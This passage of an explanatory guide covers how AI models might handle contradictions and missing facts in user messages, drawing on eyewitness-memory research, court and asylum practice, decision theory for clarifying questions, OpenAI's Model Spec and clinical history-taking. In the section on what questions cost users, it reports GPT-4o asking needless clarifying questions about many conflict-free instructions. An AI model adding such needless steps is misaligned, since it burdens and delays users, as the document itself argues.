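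Items that students listed on both of the first two tests were correct about 90 percent of the time, compared with roughly 60 to 75 percent for items they dropped or added. Added items were not significantly less accurate than dropped ones, even after the researchers allowed for the time since the students had seen the objects. More important for this question, students who dropped and added more items were also less accurate on the items they listed both times. The correlation was −0.55 across the two experiments, but weakened to −0.25 when the researchers removed a few extreme cases.

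Stanley and Benjamin think this happens because people differ in how sure they need to be before they write something down. Somebody who includes doubtful memories will make more mistakes and change their answers more from one test to the next. That seems plausible for users too, since some people type whatever comes to mind and others check their papers first.

The studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Stanley and Benjamin point out that descriptions of events are difficult to score. If a witness mentions trousers the first time and jeans the second, it isn't obvious whether they have repeated a detail or added one, and messy scoring can hide a real relationship. But a list of objects is also much simpler than an event, because it has no separate parts, such as a face, a getaway and a conversation, that a person might remember well or badly.

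The two sides differ less in practice than the correlations suggest, because most people in these experiments were accurate. In the study by Krix and colleagues, the second accounts averaged 86 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 4.8 percentage points. With a correlation of −0.50, a student one standard deviation above average in contradictions would be expected to score about 84 percent instead of 86. If accuracy on everything except the contradictions varied by a similar amount, the expected drop there would be about 1.5 points. The same calculation gives a drop of about seven points for Stanley and Benjamin's full results, and at most three without the extreme cases.

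Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, still repeat the view that an inconsistency reveals "little or nothing" about anything beyond the statement concerned. "Little" fits the evidence better than "nothing". One contradiction should barely reduce a model's trust in the tenant's other statements. Several contradictions on different subjects should reduce it somewhat more, and are a good reason to check any other fact the answer depends on.

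Doubt about one claim can also extend to claims inferred from it. If the tenant writes that the landlord is four days late returning the deposit, the tenant probably calculated that from the date they moved, so the claim is as doubtful as the date. The doubt doesn't extend to the amount of the deposit.

### The speaker's honesty

The people in these experiments had no reason to lie and were still inconsistent, so people can be inconsistent without being dishonest. Liars could still be inconsistent more often. But *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013) points out that they could also be more consistent, because a good liar may just repeat what they said before.

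In experiments, liars who had time to rehearse and were asked predictable questions were about as consistent as people telling the truth, or slightly more so. They contradicted themselves more when the questions were hard to predict, such as where the nearest diners had been sitting in a restaurant the liars had never visited. A user who types out a story in their own words is closer to the first situation, so consistency isn't much evidence of honesty.

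Even if liars contradict themselves more often, most contradictions may come from honest people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of users lie about a particular point and that liars are twice as likely as honest users to contradict themselves. The chance that a user who contradicts themselves is lying would then be about 10 percent, so a model that treated every contradiction as a lie would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

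### What jurors and courts infer

Jurors seem to draw much broader conclusions than the memory research supports. *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making* (Berman and Cutler, 1996) reports an experiment that Berman's dissertation (1995) had described in detail. Two hundred students and 100 members of the public each watched one of four versions of a 35-minute video of a bank robbery trial. The main evidence was testimony from a bank teller who had identified the defendant. The versions differed only in how she answered the defence lawyer's questions about four details, such as whether the robber wore a gold chain.

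| The teller's testimony | Participants who voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 69% |
| Added details missing from her earlier statements | 37% |
| Contradicted her earlier statements | 20% |
| Contradicted herself in court | 20% |

Inconsistency about the four details led most participants to reject her identification, even though none of the details concerned the robber's face. Berman also summarises data from 612 attempts to identify somebody from photographs. The consistency of people's descriptions was only weakly related to whether they identified correctly, with an average correlation of 0.10.

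The participants who acquitted weren't necessarily wrong, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a small extra doubt about the only important witness could reasonably change a verdict. The participants also didn't discuss the case as a jury would, and two earlier experiments had found that inconsistency made no significant difference to verdicts. But participants also counted added details heavily against the witness, and the research gives little support for that.

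Official instructions to jurors are more careful. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell quote American instructions that tell jurors to consider whether a witness has been inconsistent. Some instructions also explain how to treat the inconsistency. The Ninth Circuit's *6.9 Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, says that people often forget things and that jurors should not decide testimony is untrue merely because it differs from other testimony. California's version, in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 226. Witnesses*, tells jurors to consider whether the differences are important.

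Under an old legal principle, *falsus in uno* ("false in one thing"), jurors may reject everything a witness told them. The version in Just Security's *Proposed jury instruction for credibility of witnesses* (2024), from a New York criminal case, applies only if the witness intentionally testified falsely about a material fact. A contradiction alone doesn't meet that condition, because it may be an honest mistake.

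American asylum law gives inconsistency more weight. Asylum seekers often have few documents, so a decision can depend on whether the official or judge believes their story. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, the decision-maker must consider all the circumstances but may base a credibility finding on inconsistencies between the person's written and oral statements, whenever they were made and whether or not they were under oath. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, notes that for applications made after 11 May 2005, an inconsistency doesn't have to concern a central part of the claim.

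In an appeal published on FindLaw, Lin had left his son off his application. He explained that the boy was born from an affair, but the court found this unconvincing. It added that even one inconsistency on a relatively minor detail may justify disbelieving an applicant. Whether or not Lin's explanation was true, embarrassment is a common reason for leaving things out, as Levy and colleagues found with patients.

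In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested the assumption behind such decisions. They interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England more than once and compared the accounts. *Untested assumptions*, a review of research on credibility in legal decisions, explains that these refugees had no motive to deceive because they had come through an official programme and hadn't had to apply for asylum. Their accounts still differed between interviews, and peripheral details changed more than central ones. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and a longer gap between interviews had more discrepancies.

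The study was small, and the researchers compared accounts with each other, not with what had happened, so it can't show which details were true. But it does show that discrepancies can arise when people have no reason to lie. It also suggests that counting minor inconsistencies against applicants may do the most harm to those who have suffered most.

Dates are especially easy to get wrong. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who related traumatic events as if they had all happened within a few months, although her written statement described separate episodes spread over several years. A tenant who misdates a move by a week has made a much smaller mistake of the same kind.

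### How a typed conversation differs from testimony

The tenant's two statements are probably minutes apart, and the first is still on the screen when they write the second, so forgetting is a less likely explanation for the contradiction than it would be for a witness who speaks to the police in May and to a court in October. Typing errors, loose wording and text pasted from somebody else's email are more likely. The accuracy figures from witness research may therefore not apply here, but the general distinction between a disputed statement and the rest of the account should.

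It is also less certain that the statements really conflict, which the calculation at the start assumed. If there is an even chance that the ibuprofen user's two statements are compatible, perhaps because the user stopped taking the blood thinner last winter, then each statement has about a 69 percent chance of being true, halfway between 90 and 47 percent.

A witness also faces someone who wants to find contradictions. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell quote a manual for trial lawyers that recommends using an inconsistency to destroy a witness if there is a real one "or if you can manufacture one". Users rarely face that pressure, although a model could accidentally cause a contradiction by asking a confusing or leading question. Users also usually want advice that works, and the ibuprofen user would mainly be putting themselves at risk by lying about a blood thinner. The tenant has more to gain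 from lying, since an earlier moving date could make the landlord's payment overdue, but a model can't tell from the two dates alone whether the tenant is exaggerating or has misremembered.

A model that reads text can't see a user's face or hear hesitation, which courts often treat as signs of credibility. This may not make its judgments much less accurate. When Helm and Chen asked members of the public to judge real identifications by witnesses to a staged theft, people who relied on what the witnesses said tended to be more accurate than people who relied on non-verbal cues or the amount of detail.

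Finally, a model can usually ask the user about a contradiction, whereas a jury has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has heard. A later section covers how to ask without sounding accusing. The model also doesn't have to decide whether the tenant is credible. It can treat the moving date, and anything that depends on it, as unknown and still use the address, the landlord's name and the deposit amount when it writes the letter.

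## Deciding whether to ask, flag or go on

A model that finds a contradiction or a gap can usually ask about it, but a question delays the answer and gives the user more to do. Asking is worthwhile when the reply is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the delay and extra work.

### The decision rule

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to make that comparison. It gives each outcome a loss, a number that is higher the worse the outcome is for the user. The expected loss of an answer is the average of its possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is. A question is worth asking when

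*N* > *R* + *c*,

where *N* is the expected loss of the best answer the model can give now, *R* is the expected loss once the user has replied, and *c* is the cost of asking. In full,

*N* = minₐ Σₓ P(*x*) *L*(*a*, *x*)

*R* = Σᵣ P(*r*) minₐ Σₓ P(*x* | *r*) *L*(*a*, *x*).

Here *x* is a possible value of the decisive fact and P(*x*) is its probability. *L*(*a*, *x*) is the loss from giving answer *a* when the value is *x*, and "min" means the model picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. P(*r*) is the probability that the user gives reply *r*, and P(*x* | *r*) is the probability of *x* after that reply.

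Decision theorists call *N* − *R* the value of information, or the value of perfect information if the reply is certain to be true and settles the matter. Rao and Daumé (2018) applied this idea to clarifying questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* and credited it to a 1970 paper by Avriel and Williams. The model can always ignore the reply and give the answer it would have given anyway, so if the probabilities are right, the value can't be negative and the only reason not to ask is the time and trouble it takes.

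### The ibuprofen example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the ibuprofen user's remark about bruising probably refers to a medicine they took last winter, so the model estimates a 0.2 chance that they take a blood thinner now. A wrong "yes" could cause serious bleeding, so its loss is 100. A needless "no" leaves the user with a sore back, so its loss is 5. Asking has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has no loss.

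If the model answers immediately, "yes" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and "no" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so "no" is the better answer. If the model asks first and the user's reply is always right, the model can always answer correctly, and the only loss is the 1 for asking.

But people can be wrong about their own medicines. Suppose the reply is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the user takes a blood thinner. In 2 percent of cases the user takes one but says they don't, for a loss of 100. In 8 percent they don't take one but say they do, for a loss of 5. The expected loss after the reply is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, and asking adds 1, for a total of 3.4. If replies are right only 85 percent of the time, the total is 4.6, and the model does better to answer "no" without asking. The two options have the same expected loss when replies are right 87.5 percent of the time.

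A conditional answer avoids the wait for a reply. If reading the longer answer adds 0.3 to the total, and users pick the half that applies to them 90 percent of the time, as often as they would answer a question correctly, the total is 2.7.

| Response | User always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "no" now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask first | 1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
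| Conditional answer | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The conditional answer does best in every column, but its lead over asking a question is small. If users picked the wrong half of the answer 3 percentage points more often than they answered a question wrongly, asking would be slightly better. That could easily happen if they skim. A later section covers how to write conditional answers that people read correctly.

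The model can also answer "no" and give its reason: "No, because you mentioned a blood thinner." This flags the assumption, so a user who doesn't take a blood thinner can object. Suppose half of those users write back, each reply adds a loss of 1, and their corrections are always right. The expected loss then falls from 4 to 2.4. A short explanation can therefore provide much of the benefit of a question without making every user answer one.

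If the user's two statements are instead equally credible, the chance that they take a blood thinner is 0.5. Answering "no" without asking then has an expected loss of only 2.5, because "no" is more likely to be correct. If the model asks and the user says they don't take one, there is still a 10 percent chance that they do, assuming such replies are right 90 percent of the time. With these losses, "yes" is the better answer only when that chance is below about 4.8 percent, so the model would still answer "no" and asking would achieve nothing. Replies would have to be right more than 97 percent of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

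A more serious contradiction can make a question less useful when the cautious answer does little harm. But if ibuprofen were the only painkiller that worked for this user, a needless "no" might have a loss of 30 instead of 5. The average loss would then be 15 for answering "no" and 7.5 for asking at 90 percent reliability.

### When going on is better

Suppose the same user wants back stretches but doesn't say whether they will do them at home or at work. The model assigns a 70 percent probability to home. Giving the wrong stretches has a loss of 2, since the user would have to write again. Giving stretches for home therefore has an expected loss of 0.6, while asking has a loss of 1 even if the reply is perfect. The model should give the stretches for home and mention that they need floor space.

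This suggests a quick way to rule out some questions. If the best available answer already has a lower expected loss than the loss that asking itself would add, no reply can make the question worthwhile.

High stakes don't always justify a question. Someone with crushing chest pain might write that it started an hour ago and later that it started this morning. The model should advise calling an ambulance in either case, and asking about the time would only delay the call. The model needs to consider whether clarifying the account would change its advice, as well as how serious the subject is.

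The rule can also undervalue questions if the model considers them one at a time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the ibuprofen user takes a blood thinner and, independently, a 10 percent chance that they have a stomach ulcer, with the same losses for a wrong answer. Ruling out one danger still leaves a 10 percent chance of the other, so the answer remains "no" and neither question is worth asking alone. But if the model asks both in one message and the user rules out both dangers, it can safely answer "yes".

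### Choosing which question to ask

Rao and Daumé used the value of information to rank possible questions. In their example, someone on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system wants to configure environment variables. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer is likely to help. Asking for the make of their wifi card is a bad question because it is irrelevant. Asking whether they have one exact version with one exact kernel is too specific, since "no" would leave most of the possibilities open.

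Their formula for the value of a question *q* about a post *p* is

EVPI(*q* | *p*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *p*, *q*) U(*p* + *a*),

where *a* is now a possible answer from the poster, and U measures how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. The formula has no term for the cost of asking and doesn't compare the result with answering straight away. That makes no difference to the ranking if all the questions are equally troublesome, but it means that the formula can't show whether to ask at all. Completeness is also a weaker goal than avoiding harm. The ibuprofen user's account would be more complete with their height in it, but the advice would be the same.

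Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate both parts of the formula, using about 77,000 forum posts, each with a reader's question and the poster's answer. They then tested the system on 500 posts with ten candidate questions each. In 27.7 percent of cases, the system's first choice was a question that at least one of two experts had marked as the best. The figure was 17.5 percent for a random order and 25.2 percent for a neural network that used the same information without the formula. When the researchers removed the reader's original question from the candidates, the differences between the neural networks were no longer significant.

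The experts rarely chose the same best question. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure rose to 0.87 when two experts counted as agreeing if one's best question was at least acceptable to the other. About 85 percent of the posts had more than two questions that both experts accepted. A model may therefore not need to find the best question, as long as it avoids useless ones.

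### Choosing when to ask

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, studied whether a model can tell when clarification will help. They divided the process into three steps: deciding whether to ask, asking and getting an answer, and responding using that answer. For instance, a user who asks "Who won the US Open?" may mean the women's singles, which Coco Gauff won, but a model that doesn't ask might answer "Novak Djokovic".

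The researchers gave each method an "interaction budget", which limits it to asking about, say, 20 percent of the inputs. A good method uses the budget on inputs where clarification will turn a wrong answer into a right one. These are harder to find than inputs the model will get wrong, because a model may be wrong either because the request is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer, and clarification only helps with ambiguity. If the model can't correctly name the winner of either tournament, learning which one the user meant won't help.

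Their method, INTENT-SIM, estimates how much users' intentions vary by simulating their replies:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It generates ten possible replies from the user.
3. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of replies in group *i*. Entropy is zero if all the replies agree and rises as they spread out.

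In one example, a translator has to translate the phrase "There, on the trunk." Of the simulated replies, 60 percent refer to the storage space in a car and 40 percent to a large box. The entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80 percent of the replies refer to awards she won and 20 percent to nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. The method would therefore put the question about the trunk first.

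High entropy doesn't always mean a question is worth asking, though. If simulated replies to the ibuprofen user were split between warfarin and apixaban, two blood thinners, the entropy would be high even though the advice would be the same for both. The budget also counts every mistake as equally bad, whereas under the decision rule the size of the loss matters as much as the chance of a mistake. With the budget, a method gets as much credit for preventing a wrong sports result as for preventing dangerous medical advice.

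The results were modest. The researchers tested GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on general-knowledge questions, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, in six combinations of model and task. They scored each method on how well it distinguished inputs that would benefit from clarification from those that wouldn't, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63 and was the best of the four methods in four of the six combinations.

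With GPT-3 on general-knowledge questions, using INTENT-SIM to choose about 30 percent of the inputs to ask about gave 49 percent of the improvement that came from asking about all of them. Choosing inputs at random would have given about 30 percent. But when asking about the same share of inputs, INTENT-SIM did worse than random selection in three of the six combinations of model and task.

GPT-3 still got more than a third of the general-knowledge questions wrong when it received clarification on all of them, though its accuracy rose from 52 to 62 percent. These conditions were favourable, because the model that wrote the clarifying questions and the replies had the list of possible interpretations, and the replies always matched what the user was supposed to mean. In the ibuprofen example, a correct reply always led to correct advice, but asking is less useful when the model can still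 make mistakes after a correct reply.

### What a question costs the user

Neither study measured how much a question bothers people. Rao and Daumé did not account for it, and Zhang and Choi only limited the number of questions. The penalty of 1 for asking in the ibuprofen example is also a guess.

Some evidence suggests that delay matters to users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. This is only indirect evidence about how users react to clarifying questions, because waiting for a response is different from having to write one.

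The burden on the user also depends on what the model asks. Most people can answer a question about a blood thinner in seconds, but a tenant might have to search old emails for the exact date they returned the keys. A second or third question is likely to be more annoying than the first, especially if the user has already given the answer.

Some users may leave without replying, which could be dangerous in the ibuprofen example. Suppose that users who leave take ibuprofen anyway, with an expected loss of 20, and that replies are right 90 percent of the time. Asking then stops being better than an immediate "no" once more than about 3 percent of users leave. The model can reduce this risk by including safe advice with the question: "Please don't take any until we've checked this. Are you taking a blood thinner at the moment?" If the users who leave follow this advice, asking remains better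 until about 37 percent of users leave.

Needless questions add to the total loss. Suppose that 5 in every 100 requests contain a problem as serious as the ibuprofen one and that replies are always right. Asking about those five reduces the total loss by 15. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o asked needless questions about 40 percent of conflict-free instructions when told to look for conflicts. At that rate, it would ask 38 needless questions about the other 95 requests, which would add 38 to the loss, so telling it to look for problems would do more harm than good.

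Newer models may raise few false alarms when nobody has told them to look for problems. The models Chen and colleagues tested hardly ever reported a problem in a sound request, but they also said nothing about most of the gaps.

### When the model can't estimate the probabilities

One objection to the rule is that models don't have these numbers. Zhang and Choi's results support this objection, at least for older models, since even their best method was only somewhat better than chance at predicting when clarification would help. Models also have to guess the losses, because a needless "no" may slightly annoy one person and keep another awake all night.

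But the best decision often stays the same over a wide range of probabilities. In the ibuprofen example, if replies are always right, asking is better than giving either answer immediately whenever the chance that the user takes a blood thinner is between 1 and 80 percent. A model could be badly wrong about that chance and still make the right choice. If replies are right only 90 percent of the time, the range narrows to about 2 to 24 percent. Knowing how reliably people answer a particular question may therefore be more useful than refining the initial estimate.

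A model can also do much of the work without probabilities. It can draft an answer for each plausible value of the missing fact and compare the drafts. If they give the same advice, it has no reason to ask. If they differ, it can place the harm from a wrong answer in one of three broad classes:

- If the user can easily correct a mistake, as with the stretches, the model should go on and state its assumption.
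- If a mistake would cost money or cause embarrassment, it should do the work that doesn't depend on the fact and ask about the rest. It could write most of the tenant's letter and leave the moving date blank.
- If a mistake could cause injury or can't be undone, the model should give advice that is safe in every plausible case, and ask if the reply could lead to something better.

These classes are a reasonable approximation to the rule, but neither Rao and Daumé nor Zhang and Choi tested anything like them. They also depend on the model recognising the stakes. A request for a dessert recipe looks harmless if the model doesn't know that one of the guests is allergic to nuts. The model also has to notice that a fact is missing before any rule for asking can help.

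### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar approach without numbers. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should first try to fill gaps from the context or from trusted sources such as files and web pages, and ask the user only if they are still uncertain. If the question is trivial, it may be better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

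By default, the model should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would have serious enough consequences or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. One of OpenAI's examples of a serious mistake is sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. Where possible, the model should ask and start on the task at the same time.

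The document is most specific in its examples, which include these:

| Request | Reply OpenAI approves | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Asks about the tone and shared memories | Writes a generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assumes Rochester, New York, and invites a correction | Asks which Rochester |
| The Giants' roster | Asks which of three teams the user means | Picks the San Francisco Giants with no context to support it |
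| Translate code and output only code | Gives the code, with a comment naming the assumed environment | Asks where the code will run |
| Identify a pill from a blurry photo | Asks for the name of the medicine | Guesses ibuprofen, or only says it can't answer |

The decision rule explains why a model should ask about the pill, since guessing could be dangerous and the user may be able to read the label. The Rochester and Giants examples are harder to reconcile, because a wrong roster seems no worse than a list of colleges in the wrong city. The difference may be that one Rochester is the more likely meaning, while "Giants" could easily refer to several teams. But OpenAI doesn't specify how likely an interpretation must be before a model can assume it, or when the harm from a mistake is "too high", and leaves both to the model's judgment.

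The advice about questions is also a "guideline", the lowest of five levels of authority in the document. Developers and users can override a guideline implicitly. In the code example, the developer does this by wanting only code, so the model has to put its assumption in a comment.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely they follow it. OpenAI has also revised the guidance since October 2025. Its release notes for 18 August 2026 mention a clarification about "false or unsupported premises" but don't describe what changed.

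Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code to guide the development of its models from 2027. The draft focuses on keeping humans in control of very advanced AI, a much broader concern than when to ask a user for a missing fact.

The October 2025 *Model Spec* is less helpful about contradictions than about gaps. None of the seven examples in its section on clarifying questions involves a user who makes two conflicting statements of fact. OpenAI's rule for conflicting instructions is that a later one replaces an earlier one of equal authority. That works because people can change their minds about what they want, but the witness study by Krix and colleagues suggests it would be a poor rule for facts.

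OpenAI's honesty rule is more relevant. By default, a model shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A model that notices the tenant's conflicting dates but writes the letter with one of them, without mentioning the other, arguably breaks that rule. Only an explicit instruction can override the honesty rule, so it also has more authority than the advice about questions. If a developer's product leaves no room for questions, the developer may have ruled out asking the tenant about the date, but the model should still point out that the dates conflict.

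## Asking for missing facts: what clinical history-taking teaches

Once a model decides to ask a question, it has to choose what to ask first and how to word it. Doctors face the same problem with almost every patient when they take a history, which means finding out through conversation what is wrong, when it began, and which illnesses and medicines might matter. Medical schools teach a fairly standard way of doing this, and researchers have checked the resulting histories against hospital records, computer interviews and patients' own corrections.

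### How clinicians take a history

The Calgary-Cambridge guide, by Silverman, Kurtz and Draper, is a standard text on talking to patients. The 2004 edition, reproduced in Bradford VTS's *Calgary-Cambridge Model*, has 71 points. The ones about gathering information follow roughly this order:

1. The clinician starts with an open question, such as "What would you like to discuss today?"
2. They listen to the patient's opening statement without interrupting or steering it.
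3. They repeat the list of problems and ask if there is anything else.
4. They ask for the story from the beginning, then move from open questions to closed ones, which the patient can answer with "yes", "no" or a single word.
5. They clarify vague terms, such as "light headed", and establish dates and the order of events.
6. They summarise what they have heard and invite the patient to correct it.

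Atatürk University's *Interviewing with a Patient* (2020) tells students to save even clarifying questions until the patient has finished the story. In practice, clinicians often don't wait. For *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed recordings of 112 American consultations. Clinicians invited patients to say what concerned them in only 40, and in 27 of those they interrupted the answer after a median of 11 seconds, usually with a closed question.

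Patients who were allowed to finish took a median of 6 seconds. That figure is probably too low for a real story, because many may have been saying they had no concerns. Earlier studies found that patients talk for about 92 seconds on average if nobody interrupts them.

When a doctor interrupts, the conversation rarely returns to what the patient left out. *Doctor-patient communication*, which summarises a study by Marvel and colleagues, reports that once the discussion had settled on one concern, the chance of going back to complete the patient's list was only 8 percent. Asking "Anything else?" until the list was complete took about six seconds longer than interrupting. *a is for aphorism*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, also concludes that letting patients finish at the start doesn't lengthen the visit.

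Closed questions are still necessary. The medical students in *Educational Impact of Generalist–Specialist Collaborative Outpatient Training for Medical Students* learned that open questions miss symptoms that patients haven't noticed or don't connect with their complaint. Practising doctors rely heavily on closed questions. *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners* counted doctors' direct questions about current symptoms in 212 consultations and found 436 open questions and 1,548 closed ones. Two thirds of the closed questions suggested answers for the patient to confirm, reject or choose from.

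None of the guide's 71 points lists danger signs, which depend on the complaint. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History*, written for students in emergency departments, describes a way to find them. The clinician thinks of the illnesses that could explain the complaint and asks questions that distinguish between them, instead of working through a fixed list of topics. If a patient's life is in danger, a full history can wait. Lindner, Slagman and colleagues (2015) note in *Medical History of Elderly Patients in the Emergency Setting* that doctors often have to act on the symptoms in such cases, especially when the history is missing or unreliable.

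Clinicians also compare what the patient says with a second source. For medication reconciliation, a safety goal in American hospitals, staff list the medicines a patient reports and check the list against the record.

### How incomplete histories are in practice

Patients' accounts often differ from their medical records, even about serious illnesses. *Discrepancies between the medical record and the reports of patients* (Eze-Nliam, Cain and colleagues, 2012) covers 62 patients with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency) in a Baltimore hospital. The patients filled in a health questionnaire, on average 1.7 days after a doctor had recorded their history. Across 13 conditions, the researchers found 180 discrepancies, almost three per patient. In 55 percent of these, the record listed a condition that the patient hadn't reported, and in 29 percent, the patient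 reported a condition that wasn't in the record. The rest were differences in detail, mostly about smoking.

On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the score was 0.94 for diabetes, 0.31 for heart attacks and slightly below 0 for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). Treatment may have eased some patients' angina before they saw the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that patients know about their diabetes because they monitor their blood sugar and take medicines used only for diabetes. If so, a model may get better answers by asking what medicines someone takes or what they do every day than by asking for a diagnosis.

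Older patients often can't give a full history without help. Lindner and colleagues studied 104 people aged 75 or over in a Berlin emergency department, leaving out those with life-threatening conditions or severe pain. Medical students tried to find out each patient's medicines, illnesses, allergies and family doctor. Only 16 patients could supply all of this themselves, and another 40 could do so with papers they had brought. For 26 patients, the students never got a complete history.

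Taking a history took longer when it required a second source. The median was 6 minutes when the patient knew everything, 11 minutes with documents and 20 minutes when somebody had to contact the family doctor, which took four hours in one case. The documents could also be out of date. Among the patients whose history stayed incomplete, 11 carried a list of medicines, but only five of the lists were clearly less than three months old. The researchers didn't check whether the patients' answers were true, so the true figures may be worse.

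Some information is missing because the clinician didn't ask for it or didn't record it. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* (Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared two histories for each of 410 people who came to a Stockholm emergency department with chest pain. A doctor took one, and a computer program took the other on a tablet, choosing each question based on the patient's earlier answers. The location of the pain was unclear in 213 of the doctors' records but clear in all the computer histories.

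Doctors may have asked about details that are missing from their records, but the two histories also contradicted each other. Doctors recorded that the pain had started during physical activity in 68 patients, and about 80 percent of those patients denied this when the program asked. The comparison can't show which version was right. Most of the researchers worked at the Karolinska Institute, which owns the program, so they had some interest in the result.

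In an earlier version of this comparison, *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice* (Zakim, Braun and colleagues, 2008) found that the computer histories of 45 patients in a Stuttgart hospital contained 160 problems missing from the doctors' histories. In a case close to the ibuprofen example, one patient who had previously bled from the stomach or upper gut was taking aspirin every day, which makes another bleed more likely. Systematic questions found much more than the doctors did, although the program missed 13 problems that the doctors recorded.

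Patients who read their notes also notice mistakes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) report in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* that 21 percent of 22,889 American patients who had read at least one note said they had found a mistake, and 42 percent of those called it serious. Only about a fifth of the people invited to the survey responded, and the researchers didn't check the notes. One patient who had been sober for six years found social drinking recorded in their notes, and another found answers to questions that nobody had asked.

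Patients also withhold information on purpose, as the surveys by Levy and colleagues showed. In one sample 14 percent of people, and in the other 9 percent, had at some time avoided telling a clinician that they took somebody else's prescription medicine. Asking "What has your doctor prescribed?" would miss this even if the person answered truthfully. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports that among people who had faced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault, 48 percent in one sample and 40 percent in the other had kept at least one of these from a clinician. A model therefore shouldn't treat silence about a danger as evidence that there is none.

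### When the contradiction is in the wording

One of the Japanese medical students interviewed by Takahashi and colleagues described a patient who said he had "stopped drinking". The student took this to mean that he no longer drank at all. When the senior doctor asked whether he drank, the patient answered, "I'm still drinking."

The student concluded that patients who say they "stopped drinking" don't always mean they no longer drink at all. This patient may have cut down, or stopped for a while and started again. One student's recollection can't show how common such misunderstandings are, but it does show how a listener can make one worse. If the student had written "no alcohol" in the notes, the next reader would have seen a contradiction and might have suspected a lie.

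A model can make the same mistake in a long conversation. If it shortens "I don't take any regular medicines" to "takes no medicines", a later mention of an occasional painkiller will look like a contradiction when it isn't one. Before asking about a conflict, the model should reread the user's exact words.

Asking about something the person can count or date also helps. "When did you last have a drink?" would have told the student much more than "Have you stopped drinking?" *Developing and Validating a Coding Scheme for Clinical Reasoning in History Taking* uses the term "checking" for questions about unclear or seemingly inconsistent statements. In its example, a patient says that something lasted about two minutes, and the student asks whether the pain then became the same as it is now. The question tests the student's understanding and gives the patient a chance to correct it.

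### A procedure for a model

The steps below adapt clinical teaching to a typed conversation. They are a proposal, and the clinical studies don't test them on models.

The model should address danger signs first. If the account already describes an emergency, the reply should start with what to do, and the model should ask a question only if the answer would change that advice. If the complaint is occasionally dangerous, the model should ask about the main warning signs before the rest of the story. It can ask about several signs in one question if a "yes" to any of them would lead to the same advice.

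The next question depends on how much the user has already said. If a user writes only "My landlord is being awful about my deposit", the model should ask an open question, such as "What has happened since you moved out?" But a detailed message that ends in a specific question is already an opening statement. Replying "Tell me more about your situation" would only make the user repeat it, so the model can ask directly for the missing fact that the answer depends on.

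A model can divert a user too early, even though it can't interrupt a typed message. If its first reply to a tenant asks for the exact date of the move, the tenant may give the date and never mention that the landlord has already sent a list of deductions. Unless the user has clearly finished, it is worth asking what else happened before asking about specific details.

Clinical teachers recommend asking one question at a time. Mount Sinai's student checklist, *Communication and Interpersonal Skills*, includes this advice, and *Patient interviewing strategy and tactics in teaching professional foreign languages* explains that patients need time to give a thoughtful and accurate answer. The advice is for speech, where patients have to remember the questions while answering. On a screen, the questions stay visible, and each extra round gives the user another chance to leave.

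A reasonable compromise is for the model to ask a single question when the answer determines what to ask next, and two or three short, numbered questions together when it needs several facts regardless. The right limit is a matter of judgment, because none of these sources compares different numbers of questions in a typed message.

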